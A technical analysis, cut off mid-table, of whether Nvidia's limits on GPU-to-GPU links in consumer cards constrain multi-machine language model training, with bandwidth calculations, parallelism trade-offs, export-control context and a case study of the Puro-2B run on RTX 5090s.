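# Whether limiting GPU links inside one machine constrains multi-machine training on consumer graphics cards

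## What the cap removes and what it leaves in place

Training a large language model takes more arithmetic than one graphics processing unit (GPU) can do in a reasonable time, and often more memory than one GPU has. Engineers therefore split the work across many GPUs, commonly eight to a machine, and connect the machines with a network. The GPUs must exchange intermediate results throughout training, so slow links can leave fast chips idle.

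Nvidia's consumer GPUs, such as the RTX 5090, cost far less per unit of arithmetic than its data-centre GPUs, but they lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct link between GPUs. Nvidia's standard driver also blocks peer-to-peer access (P2P), which would let one consumer card read or write the memory of another in the same machine. Together, these restrictions limit how fast the GPUs in one machine can exchange data. It is less clear whether this intra-machine cap also limits a training run spread over a hundred machines, because the machines must also exchange data over a network that may be slower than any link inside them.

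### From one GPU to its neighbour

Suppose GPU A has to pass GPU B, in the same machine, a block of 500 million gradients, the corrections that training computes for the model's weights. At two bytes each, the gradients take up one gigabyte.

With NVLink, the block goes directly from A's memory to B's over dedicated wires. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the H100, a data-centre GPU, 18 NVLink links of 50 GB/s each, or 900 GB/s in total, and the newer B200 1,800 GB/s. These totals count both directions, so a block travelling one way gets half, and our gigabyte needs at least 2.2 milliseconds on an H100. A switching chip lets all eight GPUs in such a machine use their links at full speed at once. NVLink is also no longer limited to groups of eight, and *Harvest* (2026) mentions Nvidia systems that join 72 GPUs.

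Without NVLink, the block can still go directly between GPUs if P2P works, over PCIe, the general-purpose bus that connects GPUs, processor and network card. An RTX 5090 has a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection that carries about 64 GB/s each way, so the gigabyte takes about 16 milliseconds.

When P2P is unavailable too, the GPUs fall back on host staging, in which A's data goes into the machine's main memory and B's side reads it from there. Nvidia's *Environment Variables*, a reference page for its communication library NCCL, describes this shared-memory route as the one used between devices when "peer-to-peer cannot happen". The block now crosses PCIe twice, and *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a language model on RTX 5090 cards, puts the ceiling at 32 GB/s, half the bus speed. At that speed, the transfer takes about 31 milliseconds.

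Without NVLink, a consumer card has one-seventh the link bandwidth of an H100 (one-fourteenth that of a B200), and disabling P2P halves it again. Some published comparisons overstate the NVLink gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts NVLink at 28 times the speed of PCIe, apparently because it compares a two-way NVLink total with a one-way figure for an older PCIe generation.

Host staging is also sometimes the better route, even where P2P works. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, found that the library sometimes routes data through main memory because processors handle direct traffic between GPUs on different CPU sockets badly. Software can also limit speed as much as the route does. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s in one machine, without P2P. They got 4,300 tokens per second with NCCL and 7,800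 after replacing its transfers with plain memory copies, which a separate unit of the GPU can carry out while the rest keeps computing. On four L40S cards, professional GPUs that do have P2P, the same change made little difference (9,500 against 9,900).

The four gaming cards processed 7,800 tokens per second at 54% model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful training work. A 32-billion-parameter model still reached 51%. Both runs did most of their arithmetic in an 8-bit format and the rest in 16-bit, which has a lower peak, and Schultheis and Alistarh weight the peak to reflect that mix. Luo and colleagues do the same, so neither team's percentages are exactly comparable with figures from 16-bit training. The test used one machine with four cards and did not cover the network between machines, but it shows that capped cards don't have to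 spend most of their time waiting for each other.

### From one machine to the next

To send the block to a GPU in another machine over a plain Ethernet card, NCCL copies it from the GPU to a buffer in main memory, the operating system sends it through an ordinary network connection, and the receiving machine does the same in reverse. Better network cards support remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the card read the buffer and write into the other machine's memory with little work for the processor. The block is still copied between GPU and main memory at both ends.

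GPUDirect RDMA removes those copies. The network card reads and writes GPU memory directly, so the block passes between the GPUs through the two network cards and never touches main memory. Nvidia's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* restricts the feature to the Tesla (data-centre) and Quadro (workstation) lines and requires the GPU and network card to share a PCIe root complex, which in practice means being attached to the same processor. A path that crosses from one processor to another may be extremely slow or unreliable. GPUDirect RDMA lies outside the cap because it handles data leaving the machine, but it builds on the same mechanism as P2P, and consumer cards lack both.

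The table lists all link speeds in bytes per second, so network speeds, which are usually quoted in bits per second, are divided by eight. The figures are theoretical maximums in one direction, and real transfers are slower.

| Link | GB/s each way | Time for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, B200 | 900 | 1.1 ms |
| NVLink, H100 or H200 | 450 | 2.2 ms |
| PCIe 5.0 with P2P, RTX 5090 | 64 | 16 ms |
| 400 Gb/s network | 50 | 20 ms |
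| PCIe 5.0 with host staging, RTX 5090 | 32 | 31 ms |
| 100 Gb/s network | 12.5 | 80 ms |
| 10 Gb/s network | 1.25 | 0.8 s |
| 1 Gb/s network | 0.125 | 8 s |

The table's NVLink and PCIe figures are per GPU, while a network card may serve the whole machine. Luo and colleagues had one 400 Gb/s connection for eight RTX 5090s, which leaves 6.25 GB/s for each GPU when all eight send at once. Data-centre machines have far more network bandwidth. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) used machines that are now five years old, each with eight A100 GPUs and eight 200 Gb/s network cards, which gives every GPU 25 GB/s. Consumer clusters therefore usually have slower links both within and between machines, so comparing them with data-centre clusters cannot by itself show which link slows training.

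The speeds also suggest that the lack of GPUDirect RDMA matters mainly on fast networks. On a 10 Gb/s network, copying the gigabyte to main memory adds about 16 milliseconds at each end of an 800-millisecond transfer, and much of the copying can overlap with the sending. At 400 Gb/s, the copies take about as long as the transfer itself. On a fast network, Luo and colleagues more than doubled the speed of one common operation across three machines when they got GPUDirect RDMA to work.

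### What is missing and what is switched off

Consumer cards lack the hardware for NVLink, so no driver can enable it. Luo and colleagues concluded that Nvidia's driver is what blocks P2P, because their cards exchanged data at 56 GB/s, close to the limit of the bus, once the restriction was lifted. They reached the same conclusion about GPUDirect RDMA. Nvidia supports neither change, and the licence terms prevented the team from publishing how they enabled GPUDirect RDMA.

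Describing the P2P restriction as one on "non-data-center GPUs" is a little too broad, because a support reply in the Nvidia forum thread *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* lists Quadro RTX workstation cards among those that have P2P. The restriction applies to GeForce, Nvidia's gaming brand, and not to anything it sells to professionals. Owners of the previous generation's RTX 4090 discovered that their cards lacked P2P when Nvidia's own test programs failed on machines whose driver reported it as available. Nvidia's engineers answered in the thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* that the card does not support P2P and that future drivers would stop reporting it as available.

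Under the cap, each card keeps its full PCIe connection to main memory, and the machine can still use any network card. The cap also doesn't slow arithmetic inside the GPU, although according to Luo and colleagues, Nvidia separately halves the speed of the RTX 5090's matrix units in a mode common in training. Apart from the links, the RTX 5090 also has less memory than a data-centre GPU such as the H200 (32 GB against 141 GB). A model that fits on one data-centre GPU may therefore have to be split across several consumer cards, which adds traffic between them.

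### What the GPUs have to send

The amount of traffic between GPUs depends on how engineers divide the work. Much of it comes from all-reduce, an operation that sums data held by many GPUs and gives every GPU the result. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. As Hu and colleagues describe it, each GPU divides its block of data into as many segments as there are GPUs and passes one segment to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After one trip round the ring, each GPU holds the complete sum for one segment, and a second trip distributes these sums to all the GPUs. Each link carries nearly twice the size of the block, and the slowest link limits the speed of the whole operation because no GPU can finish without segments that came through all the other links.

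Nvidia's test tool accounts for this when it reports "bus bandwidth". It divides the size of the block by the time taken and multiplies by 2(n−1)/n for n GPUs, which is 1.75 for eight, as a reply in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains. The result can be compared with the speed of the links.

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and trains it on different data. The replicas average their gradients by all-reduce once per batch, just before they update the weights, so the messages are as large as the model but infrequent.

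Sharded data parallelism, known by names such as ZeRO and FSDP, saves memory by dividing among the GPUs what each would otherwise store in full. Schultheis and Alistarh note that dividing only the optimizer state, the running statistics behind each weight update, adds no traffic. Dividing the weights does add traffic, because a GPU must fetch each layer's weights from the others before computing that layer, and typically again for the backward pass. Schultheis and Alistarh found an odd advantage in host staging here. The weights already pass through main memory, so their program leaves a copy there after each update, and later passes read that copy instead of exchanging weights between GPUs again.

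Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs and splits each batch into small portions called microbatches. For each microbatch, a GPU sends its activations (the output of its last layer) to the next GPU and later receives gradients back. This traffic is modest, since each boundary involves only two GPUs and carries one message per microbatch in each direction. However, some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Narayanan and colleagues give the size of this "pipeline bubble" as (p−1)/m of the ideal computing time, for p stages and m microbatches. With four stages and 32 microbatches, that is about 9%.

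Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, so no GPU can finish a layer alone. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, for every microbatch. A model with 32 layers and a batch of 64 microbatches would need 8,192 all-reduces per weight update, compared with one for plain data parallelism. Each message is smaller, but the GPUs usually have to wait for it before continuing. Tensor parallelism is the form of parallelism best suited to NVLink, and Luo and colleagues left it out when they planned their run on RTX 5090s.

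### Why export controls bring the question up

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but it has treated consumer cards more leniently than data-centre chips. The think tank IAPS described the rule in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which is undated but was written when the 2025 federal budget was still a request. At that time, high-end consumer cards needed a licence but could qualify for an exception because they were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers".

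That test concerns the product's purpose and has no threshold for links. But leniency is much easier to defend if consumer cards are hard to combine into a large system. The cap on links inside one machine is an obvious reason to believe they are, but not if it has little effect on training across many machines. IAPS judged the technical obstacles in general "likely manageable" with substantial engineering. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025, and attributed the gap mainly to consumer GPUs' weaker arithmetic performance and lower memory bandwidth. It did not list links between GPUs among the main causes, which suggests they matter less, although the estimate rests on simulations and interviews rather than tests on a real cluster.

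### Two conjectures

The cap is arguably irrelevant to multi-machine training because the outer network is slower anyway. Eight RTX 5090s behind a 10 Gb/s connection share 1.25 GB/s, while host staging allows each card up to about 25 times that bandwidth. If all the GPUs form one ring, the network limits its speed, and doubling the bandwidth inside each machine changes almost nothing. The same is true to a lesser degree of a 100 Gb/s network. With one card per machine, there are no internal GPU links to cap.

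The weakness in this argument is that it compares link speeds without accounting for the traffic on each link. Engineers put the heaviest exchanges on the fastest links, so the links inside the machine can be the bottleneck even though they are faster than the links between machines.

The opposite conjecture is that the cap matters because large runs consist of groups of GPUs joined by fast links. Narayanan and colleagues concluded from their experiments that training should use tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a machine and pipeline parallelism beyond that. Their largest configuration, for a model of a trillion parameters on 3,072 A100s, split every layer across the eight GPUs of a machine and connected 64 such machines in a pipeline. Poor combinations of the two methods reduced throughput by up to half, even with fast networks. On capped cards, the eight-way split would run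 over PCIe. Without that split, the model would have to be divided some other way, with longer pipelines or more sharding.

More sharding can be costly. In the same study, sharded data parallelism without any splitting of the model fell from 144 to 44 teraFLOP/s per GPU as the team went from 384 to 1,536 GPUs on a GPT-3-sized model, while the combined method only slipped from 153 to 141. (The total batch stayed the same size, so each GPU also had less to do at a time, and the team did not try sharding and tensor parallelism together.)

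Fast links inside a machine can also reduce traffic between machines. With tensor parallelism, all eight GPUs in a machine end up with the same output, and a naive program would send it to the next machine eight times. Narayanan and colleagues instead had each GPU send one eighth of the output, which the receiving machine reassembled over NVLink. If this is typical, comparing link speeds within and between machines as though they were independent overlooks NVLink's effect on network traffic.

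It is uncertain how far this applies to consumer cards. The 2021 rule is about how best to use NVLink where it is available, not what is possible without it. The rule also depends on model size. In the same experiments, a model of 1.7 billion parameters used no tensor parallelism, one of 7.5 billion used groups of four GPUs, and only models of 18 billion or more used groups that spanned every GPU in the machine. For a small model on an ordinary network, the argument that the cap is irrelevant is hard to fault. For a model that has to span eight 32 GB cards connected to a 400 Gb/s network, link speeds alone don't show whether the cap matters, and one also has to count the bytes sent over each link.

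## How much traffic crosses each link, and when the cap binds

The examples below assume that every gradient, weight and activation takes two bytes and that each RTX 5090 does 150 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. That rate is optimistic, at 72% of the 16-bit peak that Luo and colleagues list for the card, and slower arithmetic would make the links matter less. For the links inside an eight-card machine, the examples use the bus bandwidths that Luo and colleagues measured on their servers, which were 14.75 GB/s with host staging and 27.34 GB/s with P2P. Both are less than half of what a single pair of cards reached, presumably because all eight cards share the same paths.

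### Averaging gradients

Suppose each card holds a complete copy of a model with 2 billion parameters, apart from the optimizer state, which the cards can divide among themselves without extra traffic. A sensible all-reduce then works on two levels. The cards in each machine first add up their gradients, so that each card ends up with the machine's total for one eighth of the model. The machines exchange these totals over the network, and the cards in each machine then pass the results to each other. For S bytes of gradients, g cards per machine and M machines, this takes

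T = 2S(g−1) / (g × inner bus bandwidth) + 2S(M−1) / (M × network bandwidth of one machine)

The first term follows from the definition of bus bandwidth. The second rests on a lower bound for all-reduces of this kind. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives that each participant must receive nearly twice the size of the data. With many machines, the second term approaches 2S divided by the network bandwidth.

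The 2B model's gradients take up 4 GB, so the inner term is 0.47 seconds with host staging and 0.26 seconds with P2P.

| Network per machine | Network term | Total with host staging | Total with P2P | Time saved by P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 6.40 s | 6.87 s | 6.66 s | 3% |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.64 s | 1.11 s | 0.90 s | 20% |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.16 s | 0.63 s | 0.42 s | 34% |

P2P saves 0.22 seconds in every row, though the saving's share of the total varies. Storing each gradient value in four bytes would double all the times without changing the percentages.

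The formula assumes that the two levels run one after the other. A program that ran them at the same time, on different pieces of the gradients, would take about as long as the slower level. P2P would then save nothing at 10 or 100 Gb/s, and 46% at 400 Gb/s.

Luo and colleagues measured a bus bandwidth of 19.93 GB/s across all 24 cards in three of their machines, using P2P, GPUDirect RDMA and a 400 Gb/s network. The formula gives 21.1 GB/s for that setup. Without GPUDirect RDMA they measured 8.87 GB/s, which fits the formula if the network delivered about 9 GB/s instead of 50 (assuming P2P was on in both tests). The last row of the table therefore describes a network that consumer cards can't fully use with Nvidia's own driver. At 9 GB/s, P2P saves about 16%.

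Whether 0.22 seconds matters depends on how long the cards compute between weight updates. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At that rate, 24 cards take 21 seconds to process a batch of 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the size Luo and colleagues used, and P2P saves 1% of the time. A hundred machines would process the same batch in 0.63 seconds. Synchronisation under the cap on a 400 Gb/s network also takes 0.63 seconds, and P2P would shorten each update by about a sixth. On a 10 Gb/s network, those machines would spend more than ten times as long exchanging gradients as computing, with or without the cap.

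### Splitting layers inside a machine

Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic. Narayanan and colleagues calculate this traffic as 8bsh(t−1)/t values per card, per layer and microbatch, where b is the number of sequences in the microbatch, s the number of tokens in a sequence, h the width of the layer and t the number of cards that share it. The factor of eight comes from four all-reduces, each moving the layer's activations nearly twice.

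Suppose eight cards share every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each 8,192 units wide. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, each card has to exchange 470 MB per layer. That takes 32 milliseconds at 14.75 GB/s, while the layer's arithmetic takes the eight cards 18 milliseconds. The cards mostly can't compute while they wait for each other's results, so they would be busy only 36% of the time.

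With P2P, the exchange takes 17 milliseconds and the cards are busy about half the time. Over NVLink at the H100's 450 GB/s, it would take about 1 millisecond. So Nvidia's driver accounts for a little under half of the lost time, and the missing NVLink hardware for nearly all the rest. Latency, the fixed delay of each message, hardly changes this. The four all-reduces take 56 steps in a ring of eight. Luo and colleagues measured 14.3 microseconds per transfer with host staging, so the delays add less than a millisecond in total.

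Smaller groups do better, particularly if their cards are attached to the same processor. Luo and colleagues measured 16.33 GB/s with host staging and 46.31 GB/s with P2P for four such cards. At those speeds, a four-way split of the same layer needs 36 milliseconds for arithmetic and 25 milliseconds to exchange data under the cap, or 9 milliseconds to exchange it with P2P.

The same calculation explains why Narayanan and colleagues kept tensor parallelism inside a machine even though they had NVLink and fast networks. If two eight-card machines shared each layer over a 100 Gb/s network, the network part of the all-reduces would take 21 milliseconds per layer, while the arithmetic would take only 9. At 10 Gb/s, the network part would take 215 milliseconds. Splitting a layer across more GPUs also gives each one smaller matrices, which it multiplies less efficiently.

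### Passing activations between machines

Pipeline parallelism sends bsh values across each boundary between stages, once forward and once back, which is 67 MB each way per sequence in the 70B example. A machine that holds eight layers sends 134 MB per sequence to its neighbours, whereas tensor parallelism would move 30 GB among its cards for the same eight layers. That is more than 200 times as much data, so tensor parallelism would spend longer on transfers inside the machine than pipeline parallelism would over a network as slow as 10 Gb/s.

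The duplicate outputs that NVLink helps keep off the network arise only with tensor parallelism, so they don't change this comparison. In a plain pipeline, one card computes the output and sends it once.

Pipeline traffic also grows more slowly than arithmetic as models widen. Doubling a layer's width h doubles the activations per token but quadruples the layer's weights (about 12h²) and therefore its arithmetic. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "square-cube law", because multiplying two n×n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, while the result has only n² values to send.

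The law gives an estimate of the bandwidth a machine needs. For each token, a machine with k layers does about 72h²k operations and sends 4h bytes. If it does C operations per second, it needs about C/(18hk) bytes per second. For a machine with eight RTX 5090s and eight layers of the 70B model, that is about 1 GB/s. With the exact layer size, the traffic fills 75% of a 10 Gb/s connection.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the law with one V100 GPU per server and connections of only 500 Mb/s. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with layers 768 units wide, 32% at a width of 4,096, and 82% at 12,288, the width of GPT-3. Adding 100 milliseconds of delay, roughly the delay between continents, reduced the busy time to 60% for the widest model and 3% for the narrowest.

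Making layers wider doesn't reduce the share of time that data parallelism spends on communication, because gradients grow as fast as the arithmetic. Wider layers do reduce that share for tensor parallelism, but not enough to help here. At 14.75 GB/s, layers would have to be about 16,000 units wide for the arithmetic to take as long as the communication.

### How the cap lengthens the pipeline

If tensor parallelism is too slow, the cards in a machine can hold successive layers instead. This makes the pipeline much longer, but the cap no longer limits traffic, because neighbouring cards exchange only about 0.5 GB/s in each direction.

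Suppose each replica of the 70B model occupies ten machines. Their 80 cards have 2.56 TB of memory, and the weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 1.1 TB, which leaves room for activations. With tensor parallelism, each machine is one pipeline stage, so there are 10 stages. Without it, each card is a stage that holds a single layer, so there are 80.

The pipeline bubble takes up (p−1)/(m+p−1) of total time for p stages and m microbatches. Keeping it to 20% requires m = 4(p−1) microbatches, which is 316 for 80 stages and 36 for 10. With one sequence per microbatch, a batch of 1,024 sequences is enough for 3.2 pipelines of 80 stages or 28 pipelines of 10 stages. That comes to about 260 cards without tensor parallelism (80 stages) and 2,300 with it (10 stages).

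Using fewer machines per replica would not keep more cards busy. A pipeline half as long needs half as many sequences but also has half as many cards, so the batch still keeps about 260 cards busy. The formula gives a limit of roughly t × (sequences per batch)/4 cards, where t is the number of cards that share each layer. Each card, or each group of t cards that share layers, therefore needs about four sequences of its own per update. The ninefold difference between 260 and 2,300 comes mostly from splitting each layer across eight cards.

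The network sets a second limit. Each machine holds a tenth of the model and 14 GB of gradients. Exchanging those gradients with the machines that hold the same layers in other replicas takes up to 22.4 seconds at 10 Gb/s or 2.24 seconds at 100 Gb/s. One batch takes about 11,700 card-seconds of arithmetic, so the exchange takes as long as the arithmetic at about 520 cards on the slower network and 5,200 on the faster one. If only gradient traffic mattered, the cap would cut the usable number of cards from 520 to 260 on the slower network and by a factor of nine on the faster one.

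The first of those figures is too high because pipeline traffic already fills three quarters of a 10 Gb/s connection. If we count both kinds of traffic and use the exact factor (M−1)/M, since there are few replicas, communication takes as long as computation at about 210 cards. The long pipeline can keep 260 cards busy, so the slow network becomes the limit before the cap does.

The cap slows training slightly even there, because the longer pipeline wastes time at any size. With 240 cards on the 10 Gb/s network, an update takes about 60 seconds with the long pipeline and 53 seconds with NVLink. With 480 cards, the network takes 37 seconds per update, and the cards take 36 seconds under the cap or 27 with NVLink. At that size, the cap doesn't slow training if all communication overlaps with computing, but it slows training by about a fifth if the gradient exchange has to wait until the end.

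On the 100 Gb/s network, pipeline traffic uses less than a tenth of the connection, and the ninefold difference remains. That difference is in how many cards can work at 80% efficiency, so it does not imply a ninefold slowdown.

### What the cap costs in training days

Training the 70B model on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter) takes about 334,000 updates at this batch size. With a 20% bubble, 260 cards need about 218 days and 2,300 cards need about 25. A developer with 2,300 capped cards would use more than 260 of them, though, by accepting a larger bubble or splitting each layer four ways instead of eight.

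The next table compares the options for equal numbers of cards on a 100 Gb/s network. It uses the bandwidths above and assumes that tensor-parallel exchanges don't overlap with computing. The pipeline has 80 stages when each layer sits on one card, 20 when four cards share each layer, and 10 when eight do.

| Links inside the machine | Cards per layer | Days with 320 cards | Days with 1,280 cards | Days with 2,560 cards |
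|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host staging | 1 | 186 | 79 | 61 |
| Host staging | 4 | 257 | 78 | 48 |
| Host staging | 8 | 408 | 112 | 63 |
| P2P | 4 | 189 | 57 | 35 |
| P2P | 8 | 287 | 79 | 44 |
| NVLink, 450 GB/s | 8 | 155 | 43 | 24 |

The gradient exchange would add between six and eight days to every figure if none of it overlapped with computing.

With 320 cards, the best plan under the cap takes 20% longer than with NVLink. With 1,280 cards it takes 1.8 times as long, and with 2,560 cards twice as long. Switching on P2P makes no difference at 320 cards, where the best plan doesn't use tensor parallelism. At the two larger sizes, it closes somewhat more than half of the gap. The cap therefore matters more as the cluster grows, provided the network is fast enough to support a larger cluster.

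Without tensor parallelism, the run would also take at least 44 days, no matter how many cards the developer bought. Even if each replica processed only one sequence per update, that sequence would have to pass through 80 cards and back, which takes 11.5 seconds.

These figures leave out activation recomputation, in which a GPU discards most of its activations and recalculates them when needed. This can increase the arithmetic by up to a third. Narayanan and colleagues considered it necessary for reasonably large models in a pipeline, even on 80 GB GPUs with NVLink, so it would lengthen the times in most of the rows. Capped cards need it more because they go without tensor parallelism, which would have divided much of the activation storage among eight cards.

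### Ways round the bubble

A larger batch can be split among more replicas, so the limit on the number of cards rises in proportion. Beyond a "critical batch size", though, extra sequences improve each update only slightly. In the model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt, an update at the critical size achieves half of what an infinitely large batch would. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites a fit in which the batch can grow as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens for a dataset of D tokens. For 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 9 million, a little over twice the 4.2 million assumed here. Capped cards could then work efficiently in clusters of about 560. But NVLink clusters and the number of cards a slow network can support would grow by the same factor, so larger batches don't change which limit binds first.

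Interleaving gives each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. Microbatches pass through the pipeline several times and each GPU gets its first work sooner, so the bubble shrinks by a factor equal to the number of groups per GPU. According to Narayanan and colleagues, traffic between stages rises by the same factor. Interleaving can't help the 80-stage pipeline, where each card has only one layer, but a machine with NVLink and eight layers per stage can use it, which widens the gap.

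Zero-bubble schedules split each stage's backward pass into two jobs. As *OptPipe* (2025) explains, one calculates the gradient for the stage's inputs, which the previous stage is waiting for, and the other calculates the gradient for its weights, which isn't needed until the update. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) postpones the weight gradients to fill idle time, known as the bubble. If the forward pass and the two backward jobs take equally long, one of its schedules cuts the bubble to a third of the standard schedule's without using more memory. Under the same condition, another removes the bubble entirely, but it needs at least 2p−1 microbatches for p stages and nearly twice the memory for activations.

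In tests on up to 32 A100s, throughput rose by up to 23% with about the same memory and by up to 31% with more. For a model with 28.3 billion parameters, the faster version used 74 GB per GPU, compared with 43 GB for the standard schedule.

A 32 GB card doesn't have enough memory to cut the bubble to a third, which would let about 780 capped cards work at 80% efficiency instead of 260. By Qi and colleagues' formula, one layer of the 70B model produces at least 1.1 GB of activations per sequence, even without the attention scores, and the first card in an 80-stage pipeline has to hold 80 sequences at once. That takes 91 GB with the memory-saving schedule and 181 GB with the one that has no bubble. Recomputing activations would let both schedules fit in memory, but it works poorly with splitting the backward pass, because both halves need the recomputed activations. Tang, Jiang and colleagues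 (2024) warn in *ZeroPP* that recomputing them twice could make the overhead unacceptable.

ZeroPP is more promising for capped machines. It replaces tensor parallelism inside the machine with sharded data parallelism, so each machine holds several layers and its cards divide the weights among themselves. Gathering a layer's weights twice and distributing its gradients once moves about 36h² values, regardless of how many sequences pass through the layer while its weights are in place. If U microbatches use the weights each time they are gathered, sharding needs less traffic than tensor parallelism whenever 2sUb > 9h, which in the 70B example means more than nine sequences. A card can also fetch the next layer's weights while it works on the current layer, which tensor parallelism doesn't allow.

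Sharding by itself doesn't lift the limit of four sequences per card, because each card still processes whole sequences. But it lets a card interleave layers, because the card now works on eight of them instead of one. With 640 cards on the 100 Gb/s network, 16 sequences per card per update, and each machine's eight layers treated as four separate pairs, the training run takes about 84 days. That compares with 115 days for the plain 80-stage pipeline and 80 for NVLink (76 if the NVLink cluster interleaves too). Moving one layer's weights and gradients takes 0.31 seconds under the cap, and this can run during 2.3 seconds of arithmetic. Even if none of the weight traffic overlapped with computing, it would add only about ten days.

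At this size, a suitable plan avoids most of the slowdown from the cap. It needs recomputation, which could add a third to the arithmetic. It also needs a network faster than 10 Gb/s, because interleaving in four groups quadruples the pipeline traffic. Tests by Tang and colleagues support the general approach, showing up to 33% more throughput than the usual combination that includes tensor parallelism, at similar memory use.

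The plan stops working once there are about as many cards as sequences in the batch. Narayanan and colleagues place GPT-3 beyond that point, with a batch of 1,536 sequences and roughly 10,000 GPUs. That is more than six GPUs per sequence, so several GPUs have to share the work on each sequence. They can do this through tensor parallelism or by dividing the sequence's tokens among them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare the second method to data parallelism with some extra communication in the attention layers. That extra traffic would also have to cross the capped links.

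### Epoch AI's simulator

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model uses the same bounds on traffic as the calculations above, but searches for the most efficient combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. It also accounts for latency and data movement within each GPU, which both matter little at a few thousand cards. The model reduces the neural network to its large matrix multiplications, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real training to do somewhat worse than it predicts.

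One of their results is that, if traffic were the only concern, the best plan for a very large cluster would increase tensor parallelism with the square root of the number of GPUs, and data and pipeline parallelism only with the fourth root. For small clusters over a wide range of sizes, the best plan is likely to use no tensor parallelism. In the 70B example, tensor parallelism likewise doesn't help at 320 capped cards but does at 2,560.

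Epoch AI estimates that, for a three-month run on current data-centre GPUs, efficiency starts to fall at about 2×10²⁸ operations, about 34,000 times as many as the 70B run needs. The H100 reaches its limit earlier than the older A100 because arithmetic speed increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and link bandwidth did.

*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) presents a public version of the model. Users enter the GPU's speed, the number of network levels, and the bandwidth and latency at each level. Bandwidth is per GPU and counts both directions, so a capped eight-card machine on a 100 Gb/s network would have about 30 GB/s at the first level and 3 GB/s at the second.

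To demonstrate the tool, they estimated how large a training run would have been possible with the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train the AlexNet image classifier in 2012. They assumed eight cards per machine, 8 GB/s between cards in a machine, and 1 GB/s per card between machines, and they guessed the latencies. They estimated that 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion, could have performed 10²⁶ operations in three months at over 80% of peak utilization, enough for a model as big as GPT-4.

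This is not strong evidence that modern gaming cards can scale almost indefinitely without NVLink, because the GTX 580 was so slow that links fast enough for it would hold up a modern card. The GTX 580 did 1.58 teraFLOP/s and had 8 GB/s inside the machine, or 5 GB/s for every teraFLOP/s. A capped RTX 5090 has about 0.14 GB/s per teraFLOP/s, some 35 times less (or 18 times less, allowing for the GTX 580's use of four-byte numbers). Even the H100, with NVLink, has only about 0.9 GB/s per teraFLOP/s.

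The best plan for the GTX 580s combined 1,024-way data parallelism, 32-way pipeline parallelism and 512-way tensor parallelism. With eight cards per machine, the 512-way split has to span 64 machines, which is hard to reconcile with Erdil and Besiroglu's remark that their tool confirms the practice of keeping tensor parallelism inside one machine. The split does fit the theory, because the batch can't supply enough separate work for each of 16 million cards. RTX 5090s would face the same shortage, and their links would be far less able to carry the tensor-parallel traffic needed to work around it.

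## Puro-2B: pretraining on 24 to 96 RTX 5090 cards

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, reported the most direct test of these calculations in August 2026. They trained a language model, Puro-2B, from scratch on RTX 5090s, and measured the links inside and between their machines with and without Nvidia's restrictions.

### The machines, the model and the bill

Each machine had two processors, with four RTX 5090s attached to each. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers and AI data centres, connected the machines at 400 Gb/s each. All eight GPUs in a machine shared one network card, which was attached to one of the processors. The four GPUs on that processor could reach the network card directly, while the other four had to go through the link between the processors.

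Puro-2B has about 2 billion parameters. The model card, thu-pacman's *Puro 2B Base*, lists 28 layers, each 2,048 units wide. The team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in two phases. The first phase covered 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days on 24 cards (three machines). Yanfu Investments helped the team expand to 96 cards (twelve machines) for the second phase, which covered 960 billion tokens in 7.2 days. The model averaged 57.8% on 15 benchmarks, between Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B (55.1%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (60.7%), but well below the newer Qwen3-1.7B (65.3%).

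The two phases used 22,514 GPU-hours, which cost $6,891 at $0.31 per hour. Nvidia's licence terms leave hardly any public rental market for the RTX 5090, so the team calculated the rate by spreading the cost of their own hardware and electricity over five years. At that rate, the RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as an H200 at $4 per hour. The comparison somewhat favours the RTX 5090, because the H200 price comes from a rental platform and presumably includes the owner's profit.

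The bill covers only GPU time for the final run. It leaves out data preparation, trial runs with smaller models, failed runs, evaluation, the researchers' work, storage and networking. Omitting the networking cost is significant here because the run relied on a network far faster than the ones that usually connect gaming PCs.

### The links with and without the restrictions

Because both restrictions are in software, the team could test the same hardware with and without them. The first five rows of the table compare results with P2P off and on, and the last row does the same for GPUDirect RDMA. The all-reduce figures are bus bandwidths.

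| Measurement | Restricted | Unrestricted | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s | 1.8× |
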